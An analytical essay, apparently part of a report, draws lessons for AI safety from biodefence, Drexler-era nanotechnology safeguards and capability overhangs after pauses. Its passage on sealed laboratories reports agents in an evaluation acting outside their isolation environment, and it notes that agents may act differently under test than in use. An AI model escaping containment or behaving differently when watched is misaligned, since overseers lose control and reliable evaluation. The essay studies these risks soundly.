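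The advocates answer that they can choose viruses that infect only one species and design the vaccines to spread weakly enough that they eventually disappear. The disagreement depends mainly on whether anyone can predict a virus's evolution in the wild well enough to rely on those limits. A small trial can't settle this, since rare mutations have more chances to appear in a large population. For most uses, a non-spreading vaccine in bait seems the better first choice, even though it costs more to deliver.

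Even an ordinary vaccine could help an attacker. Nielsen notes that a country could protect its own people and deny the vaccine to others, but thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk overall.

### The comparison with AI

Defensive technology in AI could include tools that detect AI-assisted fraud and software that finds and repairs security flaws. Some companies give cyber defenders early access to new models for the second purpose. Research on making an AI system behave as its developers intend is a safety technology in Sandbrink's scheme, because it changes the AI itself.

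Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, restated the idea in 2023 as "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin wants faster progress on vaccines, clean air, cybersecurity and ways for people to check information without relying on a central authority. His emphasis on decentralisation departs from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which recommended surveillance as a technology that could reduce many risks. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, which builds on both versions, asks whether designers could make tools that work only when used for defence.

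AI fits one of Sandberg's conditions badly because it is a general-purpose technology. A model that finds a flaw for the software's owner can often find the same flaw for a thief. Sandberg still thinks the approach clearly favours developing safety methods before very powerful AI.

Researchers dispute how far that is possible, because some safety research also makes AI more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety researchers helped develop it to get AI systems to do what people want. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the success of ChatGPT drew more money into AI. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, has argued that it sped up AI only modestly and that researchers needed a simple technique before they could study harder problems.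 In terms of the worked example, both sides agree that the method brought the threat forward somewhat, but they disagree about whether it brought the defence forward by more.

The dispute is harder to resolve because progress in safety is difficult to measure. Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable in general, so a better score may not mean that safety research has made progress. This is less of a problem for some safety work, such as protecting a model from theft, which does little to make the model more capable.

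### The record on the three tests

Biodefence fits the concept of differential development only in part. Officials tried to have protection ready long before Sandbrink and colleagues wrote about biotechnology, but they usually called it preparedness and seldom paired it with slowing a dangerous technology down. BioShield, CEPI and air disinfection all aim to speed up defences, so they are little evidence for slowing dangerous technologies, although DNA screening does put an obstacle in an attacker's way.

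The aim of having protection ready changed decisions. Congress promised to buy products that had no other market, and the White House made screening a condition of research money. Recent harm prompted some of the largest commitments. The anthrax letters led to BioShield, and the West African Ebola epidemic led to CEPI. Safe Genes is the clearest case of a funder acting before the harm it feared had happened.

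Most of the evidence that protection changed outcomes comes from natural disease, mainly from the COVID-19 vaccines and, on a smaller scale, from the use of a smallpox vaccine against mpox. We have no comparable evidence for deliberate attacks. They are so rare that a decade without one is little evidence that defenses work, and a supplier that refuses a DNA order seldom learns whether the customer was dangerous.

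## What happened to the safety plans made for nanotechnology?

The largest biodefence programmes followed an attack or an epidemic, but engineers worked out safety rules for molecular manufacturing in the 1980s and 1990s, before anyone could build the machines. Nobody has built them since. Meanwhile, manufacturers put ordinary nanomaterials into products, and regulators struggled even to find out which materials were on sale.

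### Drexler's plans of 1986

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described the *assembler*, a molecular machine that would hold reactive molecules in chosen positions so that they bond into a designed structure. An assembler could also build copies of itself. In Drexler's example, each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, so one machine would become about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. If such machines could feed on living matter, they might consume it faster than anyone could respond. Nanotechnologists called this "grey goo".

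Drexler expected someone to develop assemblers eventually, so he looked for ways to live with them. The public would get *limited assemblers*, which could make useful products but could not copy themselves. In the Foresight Institute's later restatement of the plan, regulators would inspect each new design once, and anyone could then make the product cheaply, so people would have little reason to break the rules.

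Researchers would use *sealed assembler laboratories*, where they could try any design, even a dangerous one, because only information could get out. Drexler imagined a laboratory the size of a thumb that would destroy its contents if anyone forced it open. A wall one centimetre thick would be 10,000 times the width of a device one micrometre across, equivalent to holding a human prisoner behind a wall several kilometres thick. A spark of static electricity could incinerate the device. Researchers could also work remotely, so somebody in Texas could run an experiment in Maine.

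*Active shields* would be tiny machines spread through the environment to find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack bacteria.

These protections depend on each other. The information that leaves a sealed laboratory could include a weapon design, which is harmless only while nobody outside has an assembler that can build it. One stolen or home-made general assembler would defeat both the laboratory wall and the limits on public machines. The Foresight Institute's restatement assumes that somebody will eventually get one, and treats regulation mainly as a way to delay this, perhaps for several decades, while the shields are built. The restatement thus describes differential development without using the term, 16 years before Bostrom's paper.

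### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Guidelines turned some of these ideas into rules for engineers. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reproduce the core of an early version, which they had helped to write. That version's first rule for developers is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. In the 2006 draft, Jacobstein defines an *autonomous replicator* as a device that carries both the machinery and the instructions to build another like itself.

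In a *broadcast architecture*, the machine carries no instructions. A transmitter sends them in encrypted form from outside, so the operator can stop every machine by switching the transmitter off. In a *vitamin architecture*, the machine needs a fuel or ingredient that doesn't exist in nature, so an escaped machine soon runs out of it.

The Guidelines also tried to prevent self-copying machines from evolving. Living things can evolve because most copying errors leave the rest of the genome readable. If a machine stores its blueprint in a suitably encrypted form, a single error scrambles the whole blueprint, and the faulty copy fails completely instead of working slightly differently. Designers could add expiry dates and a record of every copy.

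Nobody has tried these safeguards in an artificial replicator, but biologists have tried the vitamin idea in a living one. In 2015 a Harvard team altered *E. coli* to need an artificial amino acid, and found no survivors among about 100 billion cells grown without it. The result is encouraging about accidents but less so about sabotage, because a saboteur could supply the missing ingredient or redesign the organism to do without it. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls.

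Compliance with the Guidelines was voluntary. Later drafts were scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would grade their own compliance from 0 to 5. The first corporate supporter, in June 2000, was Zyvex, a Texan company where Freitas and Merkle both worked, so its support is weak evidence of what outsiders thought. Its chief executive wanted funding agencies to demand a pledge of compliance before paying for advanced work. Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made organisations reluctant to adopt the Guidelines.

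### Factories without replicators

In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler questioned whether anyone needed replicators at all, in a paper called "Safe exponential manufacturing". Exponential growth in production had seemed to require small machines that copy themselves. Phoenix and Drexler argued that a factory could make a second factory under outside control, even if no machine inside it could copy itself. Such factories could not survive in the wild, but their number could still grow exponentially. If each desktop factory made another every day, one would become about a billion after 30 days (2^30).

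The machines in such a factory would stay fixed in place, receive prepared chemicals and power, and follow instructions from a computer. Jacobstein compares a machine taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. A machine that could run wild would have to carry its own blueprint, move around, find raw materials and break them down. The extra equipment would make it harder to design and worse at manufacturing.

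This meant a manufacturer would have no commercial reason to build a dangerous replicator and could hardly build one by accident. Phoenix and Drexler thought governments could and should ban anything resembling one, since the ban would cost industry almost nothing. They worried more about cheap and abundant weapons of other kinds, which would be easier to make and would attract military money.

### Joy, Smalley and the case against bans

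Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had wanted to go much further. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He expected the breakthrough to assemblers within about 20 years and found some of Drexler's safeguards naive. He argued that an active shield could itself start attacking the living world, as the immune system sometimes attacks the body.

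Joy cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He admitted that relinquishing nanotechnology would be harder to verify, because companies would want it for ordinary products. Inspectors would have to examine computer files and trade secrets as well as buildings, and scientists would have to report colleagues who broke the rules.

Jacobstein opposed a general ban for much the same reasons as Bostrom. He argued that even if a ban were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% of developers could still build the dangerous version, and that countries that obeyed the ban would fall behind those that didn't. He also noted that massive violations of the biological weapons treaty began almost at once.

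The same arithmetic is a problem for voluntary guidelines, which a careless or hostile developer can ignore even more easily than a ban. Jacobstein responded by proposing defences as well, though he accepted Joy's point that an artificial immune system might attack what it protects. He called for several layers of security and constant improvement, which is a reasonable engineering aim but did not show that a safe shield was possible. Joy took part in a Foresight workshop discussion in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which Jacobstein added to the next draft.

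Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, thought the argument unnecessary because the machines were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters in which he and Drexler debated this. Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go.

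Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the protein-making machines in cells, build molecules precisely without them, and he argued that an assembler would only have to bring reactive molecules together in the right position. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and so cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. He added that without something like an enzyme to guide the reaction, pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong product. Drexler said that designers could choose reactions that needed only the right positioning. Smalley suspected that there would be very few such reactions.

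Experiments would have to determine how long that list is, and the letters contained none that could. The New Atlantis (2004) concluded that Drexler and Smalley seemed to be talking past each other. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems could achieve, and it recommended experiments. Protein designers have since made progress on some of the early steps Drexler proposed, though a general-purpose factory is still a long way off. Joy's 20-year forecast was wrong, but that doesn't prove Smalley was right about the chemistry.

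Smalley also feared that frightening stories would make nanotechnology lose public support. He ended his last letter by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought that false reassurance would eventually cause a worse backlash. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, preparing for assemblers wasted some workshops and a few people's careers, but dismissing the danger would have left everyone unprepared if he was wrong.

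### What came instead

Nanotechnology funding went to nanomaterials. The US government started the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the beginning of the century, and it came to cover work at 25 federal agencies. In a preface to a later edition of his book, Drexler recalled that molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. Regulators faced a hazard from particles that people might breathe, swallow or absorb through the skin.

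Particle size matters because chemical reactions happen at surfaces. For a fixed mass of round particles, total surface area is inversely proportional to diameter, so a gram of 10-nanometre particles has 100 times the surface area of a gram of one-micrometre particles of the same material. Small particles may also pass through barriers in the body that stop larger ones.

The danger of a nanomaterial can depend as much on its shape as on its size. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like those from long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not. The experiment showed that some nanotubes could be dangerous once they reached this tissue, but because they were injected, it could not show how many would get there from factory air.

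*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, had already called for immediate research into the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for rules to limit exposure. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. Its panel found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible.

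### Voluntary reporting and its results

Britain and the United States first asked companies to volunteer information. The British scheme opened in September 2006 and had received 11 submissions by December 2008, nine from industry and two from universities, according to the EPA's report on the American scheme, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009).

The EPA, the US environmental regulator, launched its programme in January 2008. Officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and gave presentations at over 30 meetings. By the July deadline, 16 companies and associations had reported 91 materials, and by December, 29 participants had reported 123. Most submissions described the material and its uses, but very few included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. A second part of the programme invited companies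 to help produce new safety data, and four agreed.

The EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had not been reported to the programme. It based this on a suppliers' catalogue and an inventory of consumer products that seemed to contain nanomaterials. The figure is rough, because both sources included unchecked entries and some of the products were outside the EPA's authority. Even if the estimate was far too high, companies had not reported most of the nanomaterials on sale.

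The EPA still considered the scheme successful at that stage because the agency had learned a good deal in less than a year. The Environmental Defense Fund was much harsher in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety*, and complained that companies had marked much of the information as confidential. The critics had the better case on the most important question, whether the materials were safe. The incentives were poor from the start, because a company that took part had to do paperwork and draw attention to possible hazards in its own product, while a competitor that stayed silent lost nothing.

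In 2007 the same environmental group, then called Environmental Defense, and the chemical company DuPont published a more demanding voluntary scheme, the Nano Risk Framework. Under it, a company would describe a material and its uses, follow it from production to disposal, evaluate the risks, choose precautions, record a decision and review that decision as evidence arrived. DuPont tried the process on three materials, including iron nanoparticles for cleaning polluted groundwater. It decided not to use the nanoparticles at its own sites until it knew more about what they turned into underground.

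So a voluntary process could change a company's decision when the company went through it. But DuPont was not typical, because it had helped design the framework and had chosen to take part. A coalition of labour and environmental groups rejected the project in 2007, partly because they feared that voluntary rules would delay binding ones.

### What became mandatory

American law already required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical. The EPA judged whether a chemical was new by its molecular identity, not its particle size. Carbon nanotubes counted as new, but a nanoparticle of a substance already on the official list did not, even if it behaved differently in the body. Between 2005 and the end of 2008, the EPA reviewed more than 50 notices for new nanoscale chemicals. Where it saw a need, it restricted uses, required gloves and respirators, limited releases or ordered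 tests, none of which it could do under the voluntary scheme.

The EPA proposed a reporting rule to fill the gaps left by voluntary reporting (EPA 2015) and adopted a final version in January 2017. Companies had to report once on nanoscale forms of existing chemicals, including their production, uses, exposures and known hazards. The rule did not require new safety tests, so a company with no toxicity data could comply without producing any.

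France opened a compulsory register in 2013 and received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. Britain, with an economy of similar size, received 11 submissions. The counts aren't directly comparable, because French importers and distributors had to declare as well as manufacturers, and several of them could declare the same material. Still, so large a difference suggests that compulsion mattered. The European Union also made nanomaterial labels compulsory, on cosmetics from 2013 and on food from late 2014, and has required specific safety information about nanoscale forms under its main chemicals law since 2020.

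### Did the fear of grey goo help?

Drexler wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition between countries. The taboo he later described fits this account, but he had an obvious interest in explaining why his field had lost its funding. Smalley's technical objections and the appeal of quicker commercial results may have mattered as much as the fear of runaway machines.

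There is less evidence that ordinary people were frightened. Smalley read 30 of the best essays by Houston schoolchildren on why they were "nanogeeks", and found that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible and most of the writers were deeply worried. But because of the topic and the selection, the essays are weak evidence about children in general. In a 2004 survey of American adults by Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, about 12% chose runaway nanorobots as the most important risk to avoid, compared with about 32% who chose the loss of privacy and 19% who chose breathing in particles.

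Fear of grey goo may have helped toxicologists. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about it, and within months the government asked for the inquiry that became the Royal Society report. The inquiry moved the discussion from replicators to particles. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because ETC, a Canadian campaign group, had already drawn attention to the dangers of particles and called for a moratorium.

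It is hard to find a toxicology project that lost funding because of talk about replicators. The EPA's lack of data had more ordinary causes, such as a legal definition that left out particle size and a reporting scheme that was voluntary for companies. On this evidence, attention to grey goo harmed research on molecular manufacturing more than it harmed work on nanomaterials.

### Lessons for AI

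In *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2023, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University drew lessons from nanotechnology for AI and other new technologies. They recommended involving a wide range of people early, including social scientists and the public, and studying a technology's risks and social effects while it is still developing.

The advice about research still holds, but a government has to check what it is paying for. In 2006 Maynard examined the projects that the US government counted as research on nanotechnology's risks. The official figure was about $38 million a year, but he estimated that only about $11 million went to projects highly relevant to risk. AI has a similar problem, since some research that companies call safety work mainly makes their products more useful.

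AI products are already in general use, so it is too late to involve the public early in AI as a whole, but developers and governments can still involve it early in particular decisions, such as whether to use AI in a court or a school. The nanotechnology record gives less support to the idea that early discussion prevents harm. The field has had no great public disaster, but that may be because many of its products were not very dangerous.

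The reporting schemes suggest that voluntary requests may produce very little information. AI regulators have one advantage because a handful of well-known companies make the most capable models. A voluntary scheme could therefore reach most of the leading developers but still collect too little information about hazards, which was also the weakest part of the submissions to the EPA.

### Sealed laboratories and bounded services

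AI developers often test dangerous abilities in isolated computing environments, which resemble Drexler's sealed laboratories. But a micrometre-wide device has almost no chance of escaping through a centimetre of solid material, whereas an AI agent is contained largely by software, and finding software flaws is one of the abilities developers test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation the previous month had acted outside the environment meant to isolate them.

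Drexler's laboratory could also safely release information as long as people outside lacked the machines to use it. An AI model is information, and the code it writes can run on computers that people already own. AI developers therefore have to restrict the flow of information, for example by cutting the agent off from the internet. This makes the test less like normal use, so an agent that behaves well in the test may behave differently in normal use.

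Drexler later made an argument about AI similar to his case for factories without replicators. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many AI services, each with a limited task, could together provide what people want from a superintelligent agent. Some of these services could help improve AI. No single system would have to pursue long-term goals of its own, just as no machine in the nanofactory has to copy itself.

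The comparison between nanotechnology and AI is weakest on economic incentives. A free replicator carries equipment that a manufacturer doesn't need, so the safe factory is also more efficient. But in AI, independence is useful, because an agent that can plan and act for hours saves its user work. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that economic pressure would push AI from tools towards agents for this reason, and companies now sell agents. Drexler's supporters can answer that an agent with a fixed task and a deadline is still a bounded service. That is a fair description of many commercial agents, but somebody has to enforce the bounds, and competing companies have a reason to loosen them.

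### What the plans changed

The safety plans for molecular manufacturing pass the first test of transfer, because the early planners used these concepts to describe their own field. Drexler wanted defences ready before attackers could build replicators, and the sealed laboratory was a way to test a device before releasing it.

The safety plans changed few decisions. Their most notable influence was on the US Congress in 2003. Foresight's president testified to a House committee, and the Guidelines helped shape an amendment that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and defensive technologies. The final law kept a study of responsible development that included self-replicating machines, although Freitas and Merkle wrongly complained that it required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. No agency adopted the Guidelines as binding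 rules.

The third test cannot be applied to molecular manufacturing, because there were no machines that could cause harm or need containing. The record therefore does not show whether any of the safety plans would have worked.

Regulators changed many decisions about nanomaterials, mostly with tools they already used for other chemicals. Respirators and enclosed equipment reduce the dust workers breathe, but evidence about illness is scarce and hard to interpret. In 2009 Chinese doctors linked nanoparticles to severe lung disease in seven factory workers, two of whom died. Other scientists disputed the cause because the workers had also been breathing fumes in a badly ventilated room. Asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, and if some nanotubes act the same way, it is too early to know whether the precautions have worked.

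## Does capability overhang occur outside computing?

Capability overhangs do occur outside computing. One kind is a stock of unbuilt designs. Engineers designed products for molecular manufacturing, and wrote safety rules for it, long before anyone could build the machines. Biology has had several overhangs since 2012. In each, one step of the work suddenly became much faster, and the next slow step then limited how much changed in practice.

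### What has to pile up

In AI, "capability overhang" most often refers to spare hardware. Some hardware is left spare after training because training a model takes far more chips than running it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that about eight can run it. If so, the training cluster could have run about 1,250 copies at once.

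People also use "overhang" for abilities that a trained model has but nobody has yet got it to show. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems for one of OpenAI's models. Its score on one set of problems rose from about 18% to 79% without any further training, so earlier tests without those words would have badly underestimated its ability.

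Lastly, an overhang can mean the potential for catch-up after a pause, which is the gap between what developers are doing and what they could quickly do if the rules allowed it.

In all three cases, one input is missing while the others accumulate. The missing input is software in the first case, a good prompt in the second and permission in the third. When it arrives, output rises until something else runs short. If designs have become five times better but the factories can only double their output, output doubles. Predicting a jump therefore requires knowing the next bottleneck as well as how much has accumulated.

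### A worked example

Suppose a government stops companies from building a certain machine for six years but lets them keep designing it. If the designs improve by 30% a year, the first machine after the hold will be 1.3^6, or about 4.8, times as good as the last one before it. But designers usually learn a lot from machines in use. If they can improve the designs by only 10% a year without testing them, the new machine will be 1.1^6, or about 1.8, times as good.

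Without the hold, the machines would have improved by 30% a year and also become 4.8 times as good after six years. So in the first case the hold causes no lasting delay, and six years of progress arrive at once. In the second case, the 1.8-fold jump equals about 2.2 years of ordinary progress. If growth then returns to 30% a year, the technology stays about 3.8 years behind where it would have been.

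The more progress depends on feedback from use, the smaller the overhang. AI Impacts thinks that after a pause, AI progress would fall somewhere between catching up fully and resuming at the old rate, but doesn't know where. Developers learn from each training run, so a very large run would go better if they had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier.

### Drexler's design-ahead

Drexler expected an overhang in nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* he used the term *design-ahead* for designing things that nobody can build yet. Engineers could model molecular machines on computers for years before the first assembler existed, and many products could follow soon after it. Bostrom applies the same idea to malicious use, in a scenario where dangerous designs are on the internet before anyone can build them.

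The prediction of a sudden breakthrough holds only if the assembler is the only important thing missing and the designs work more or less as drawn. The British physicist Richard Jones doubted the second condition in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). At the scale of molecules, parts stick together and heat constantly shakes them, so rigid gears and shafts that look fine in a drawing might fail. If so, progress would be gradual, because designers would need to build and test many generations of real parts, whereas a finished product that only needs permission could be used as soon as it was approved.

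Drexler's route to the assembler also had many steps. In 1981 he proposed starting with protein design, because proteins are molecular machines that cells already make. Progress was slow for decades, and researchers did not design a protein with a completely new fold until 2003. One contributor to the forum discussion *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* thinks Drexler underestimated the basic science.

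### AI and protein design

Protein science also had an overhang. Laboratories had spent half a century working out the shapes of proteins, one at a time, and had put about 170,000 of them in a public database. Cheap DNA sequencing had added many millions of protein sequences whose shapes nobody knew. The field lacked software that could predict a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this for many proteins about as accurately as a laboratory experiment, and by July 2022 the company had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million.

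Design improved soon afterwards. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington released RFdiffusion, which generates new protein shapes much as image generators produce pictures. About 19% of the proteins it designed to stick to chosen targets did so in the laboratory, roughly a hundred times the success rate of the group's older method. In 2025 the group and its partners reported small designed proteins that blocked cobra toxins and kept mice alive. Medicines have come more slowly, and faster design does not shorten the time patients take to respond to an antibody. In late 2025 Generate:Biomedicines began large final-stage trials of an asthma antibody that it had improved with AI.

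Protein design had held up Drexler's plan, and in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* (2024) he announced that AI had removed the obstacle. A later version, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, is cautious about what follows. Drexler still considers the physical principles straightforward, but writes that "the chain of required developments remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices to come. He tells readers they can largely set the subject aside for now, because more ordinary advances in robotics and automated research will have similar effects.

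He also expects design to be the bottleneck again, with AI setting the pace. If so, there is unlikely to be a large stock of finished designs ready to build when the tools improve. AI could still shorten each stage a great deal, so the whole series might take much less time than it would with human designers. But even a fast series of stages would give people some warning, which a single jump from a stock of finished designs would not.

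### CRISPR after 2012

CRISPR spread much faster. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues published the method in June 2012. Other groups had edited human cells with it by January 2013, and the number of CRISPR papers roughly doubled each year for the next few years.

Before CRISPR, researchers editing genes had to engineer a new protein for each place they wanted to cut, which was slow and took special skill. With CRISPR, they keep the same protein and change only a short piece of RNA, which a supplier can make to order in days. Nearly everything else was already in place when CRISPR arrived. Biologists had the genome sequences, knew how to grow cells and get DNA into them, and could cheaply sequence the results. The laboratory skill required had limited gene editing to specialists, and CRISPR largely removed that limit.

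Medical use took longer, with the first treatment approved more than eleven years after the 2012 paper. For this treatment, doctors take stem cells from the patient, send them away for editing, clear the patient's bone marrow with chemotherapy and put the edited cells back. Each patient needs a separate manufacturing run, and the developers had to follow patients long enough to see whether the treatment was safe. Getting the editor into most organs inside the body is still hard. The liver is easier to reach, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using an editor that they and their partners had designed, made and tested in about six months.

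Some of these constraints only slow people who accept them. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, five years before regulators approved any CRISPR medicine. He used an existing technique and skipped the safety testing that other scientists thought essential, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Predictions that a technology will spread slowly because testing is slow therefore apply to careful users. A careless or malicious user is limited by physical bottlenecks, such as skill, materials and manufacture.

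### The vaccine of January 2020

The COVID-19 vaccines show the same pattern on a shorter timescale. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalised their vaccine's sequence on 13 January, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. A trial of about 30,000 people began on 27 July, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

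Moderna's vaccine took 340 days to go from the choice of sequence to authorisation, and human trials and review accounted for 277 of those days. Part of the wait was unavoidable, because a trial of this kind has to run until enough volunteers catch the disease. It would have taken longer if the virus had been rarer that autumn. In Moderna's trial, 196 people caught the disease, of whom 185 had received the placebo and 11 the vaccine, giving an efficacy of about 94%.

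The vaccine could be designed in two days only because of a large stock of earlier work. In 1990, researchers first got mouse muscle to make a protein from injected mRNA. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change to mRNA that reduced the immune system's reaction to it. Other scientists developed the fatty droplets that carry mRNA into cells, and work on MERS, a related disease, had shown how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. Some of this work had been through small human trials, so the stock was better tested than Drexler's designs, although no regulator had yet approved an mRNA vaccine.

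Manufacturing was the next bottleneck. The US government paid companies to make doses before the trials had finished, accepting that it might have to throw them away. Even so, Pfizer cut its target for 2020 from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because it had trouble getting raw materials. If the government had waited for the results before paying for production, far fewer doses would have been ready when the trials ended.

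### Does a pause on AI store up a jump?

OpenAI used the overhang argument in February 2023, writing that getting to powerful AI sooner would probably mean a slower final advance because the new systems would have less spare compute to use. The case against a pause is similar. Chips keep improving during the pause, but developers may not use them for bigger models. When the pause ends, somebody trains a model far beyond any that people have experience with. Safety researchers will have spent the pause studying weaker models and will have little time to study the new one.

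A reader replying to the essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimates that effective compute could jump by a factor of about 32,000 after a three-year pause. The estimate multiplies a factor of 64 from three new generations of chips, each four times better, by another 64 from better algorithms and eight from spending that doubles every year. But Nvidia had been taking about two years over each generation, so three years would bring a factor of about eight from chips (4^1.5), not 64. That correction alone reduces the total to about 4,000. If these growth rates are right, most of the increase would also have happened without a pause, but more gradually.

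The essay itself answers that the stocks would also grow more slowly. If developers cannot train larger models, they buy fewer chips, chipmakers invest less, and fewer people go into the field. The essay adds that even a large overhang leaves safety researchers less time only if developers use it up faster than they would have made the same dangerous advances without a pause. If those advances would have taken two years anyway, and developers need two years to use up the overhang, researchers lose no time.

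Some readers replied that Nvidia also makes graphics cards for games and that customers would still want chips to run existing models. The point about games is now weak, since data centres provided almost nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. The point about existing models is stronger. Much of the disagreement is about what kind of pause people have in mind, because a cap on the largest training runs would leave most of the demand for chips in place, unlike a halt to nearly all AI work.

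### Do algorithms pile up without more compute?

In the worked example, the answer depends on feedback, and there is now some evidence about this for AI. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs, an older type of language model, and compared them with Transformers, the type behind today's chatbots. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the smaller improvements since 2017 gave no such growing advantage, and together they added little.

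Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two advances of the first kind account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. This required extrapolating very far, because their largest models had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). If the estimate is roughly right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was a few old ideas becoming more valuable as computers grew.

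Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to a pause. With compute growing as it actually did, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025. With compute fixed at a low level, it would have doubled only about every 13 months, and nearly all of that progress came from one change, the switch to Transformers. A cap on training runs should therefore limit capability more effectively than earlier estimates suggested.

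Forethought points out that an algorithm that gives a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain with much more compute. If chips accumulate while compute is capped, a minor algorithmic discovery made during that time could become a major one when the cap is lifted. Forethought is also sceptical of plans to hold back algorithms while compute keeps growing, because with enough compute even a badly made Transformer would be so much better than an LSTM that researchers could hardly miss it. On this evidence, restricting the growth of compute is safer than letting it grow and hoping that nobody finds the better algorithm.

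AI systems that do AI research could weaken this conclusion, because they might find better algorithms without any new chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in compute or staff, if each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability made research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is about 9%, but they think it is rising. If it reaches 15%, algorithmic improvements would accumulate quickly during a pause that limits only compute.

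A secret project could also catch up with a leader that pauses. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calculates that if the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years. If it halves every 13 months, catching up would take about three and a half years. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability to one long pause that ends all at once. That would also help with the overhang, because raising the limit in steps would release the accumulated progress gradually.

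### Evidence from earlier pauses

If pauses in a technology's progress regularly led to sudden jumps afterward, other technologies should provide examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for them in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress almost stopped in 1939 because of World War II, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend line.

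In this case, the missing input kept improving because aircraft makers paid for it, so its development didn't depend on demand for fast cars. By contrast, AI developers are now the main customers for AI chips. AI Impacts also notes that temporary bans are seldom lifted completely. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, and later resumed them under stricter rules. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause than leap ahead.

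In the discussion under *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, readers suggested the US navy between the world wars as a counter-example. The reply was that a navy's size depends mostly on international politics and that no other great power's navy followed the same pattern.

The nuclear test pause that began in 1958 is a better counter-example. When the Soviet Union ended it in September 1961, it exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. Weapons scientists could keep designing and preparing during the pause, and the state wanted the results badly enough to pay for them. This burst of testing fits the pattern of catch-up quite well, although a jump in the number of tests is not the same as a jump in military power.

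AI is more like this case than like most of the technologies in the graphs, because governments and companies both want it very much. The graphs are still a good reason not to assume a leap after every pause, but they are weaker evidence about a pause in which rivals keep buying chips and preparing to restart.

### Overhang on the three tests

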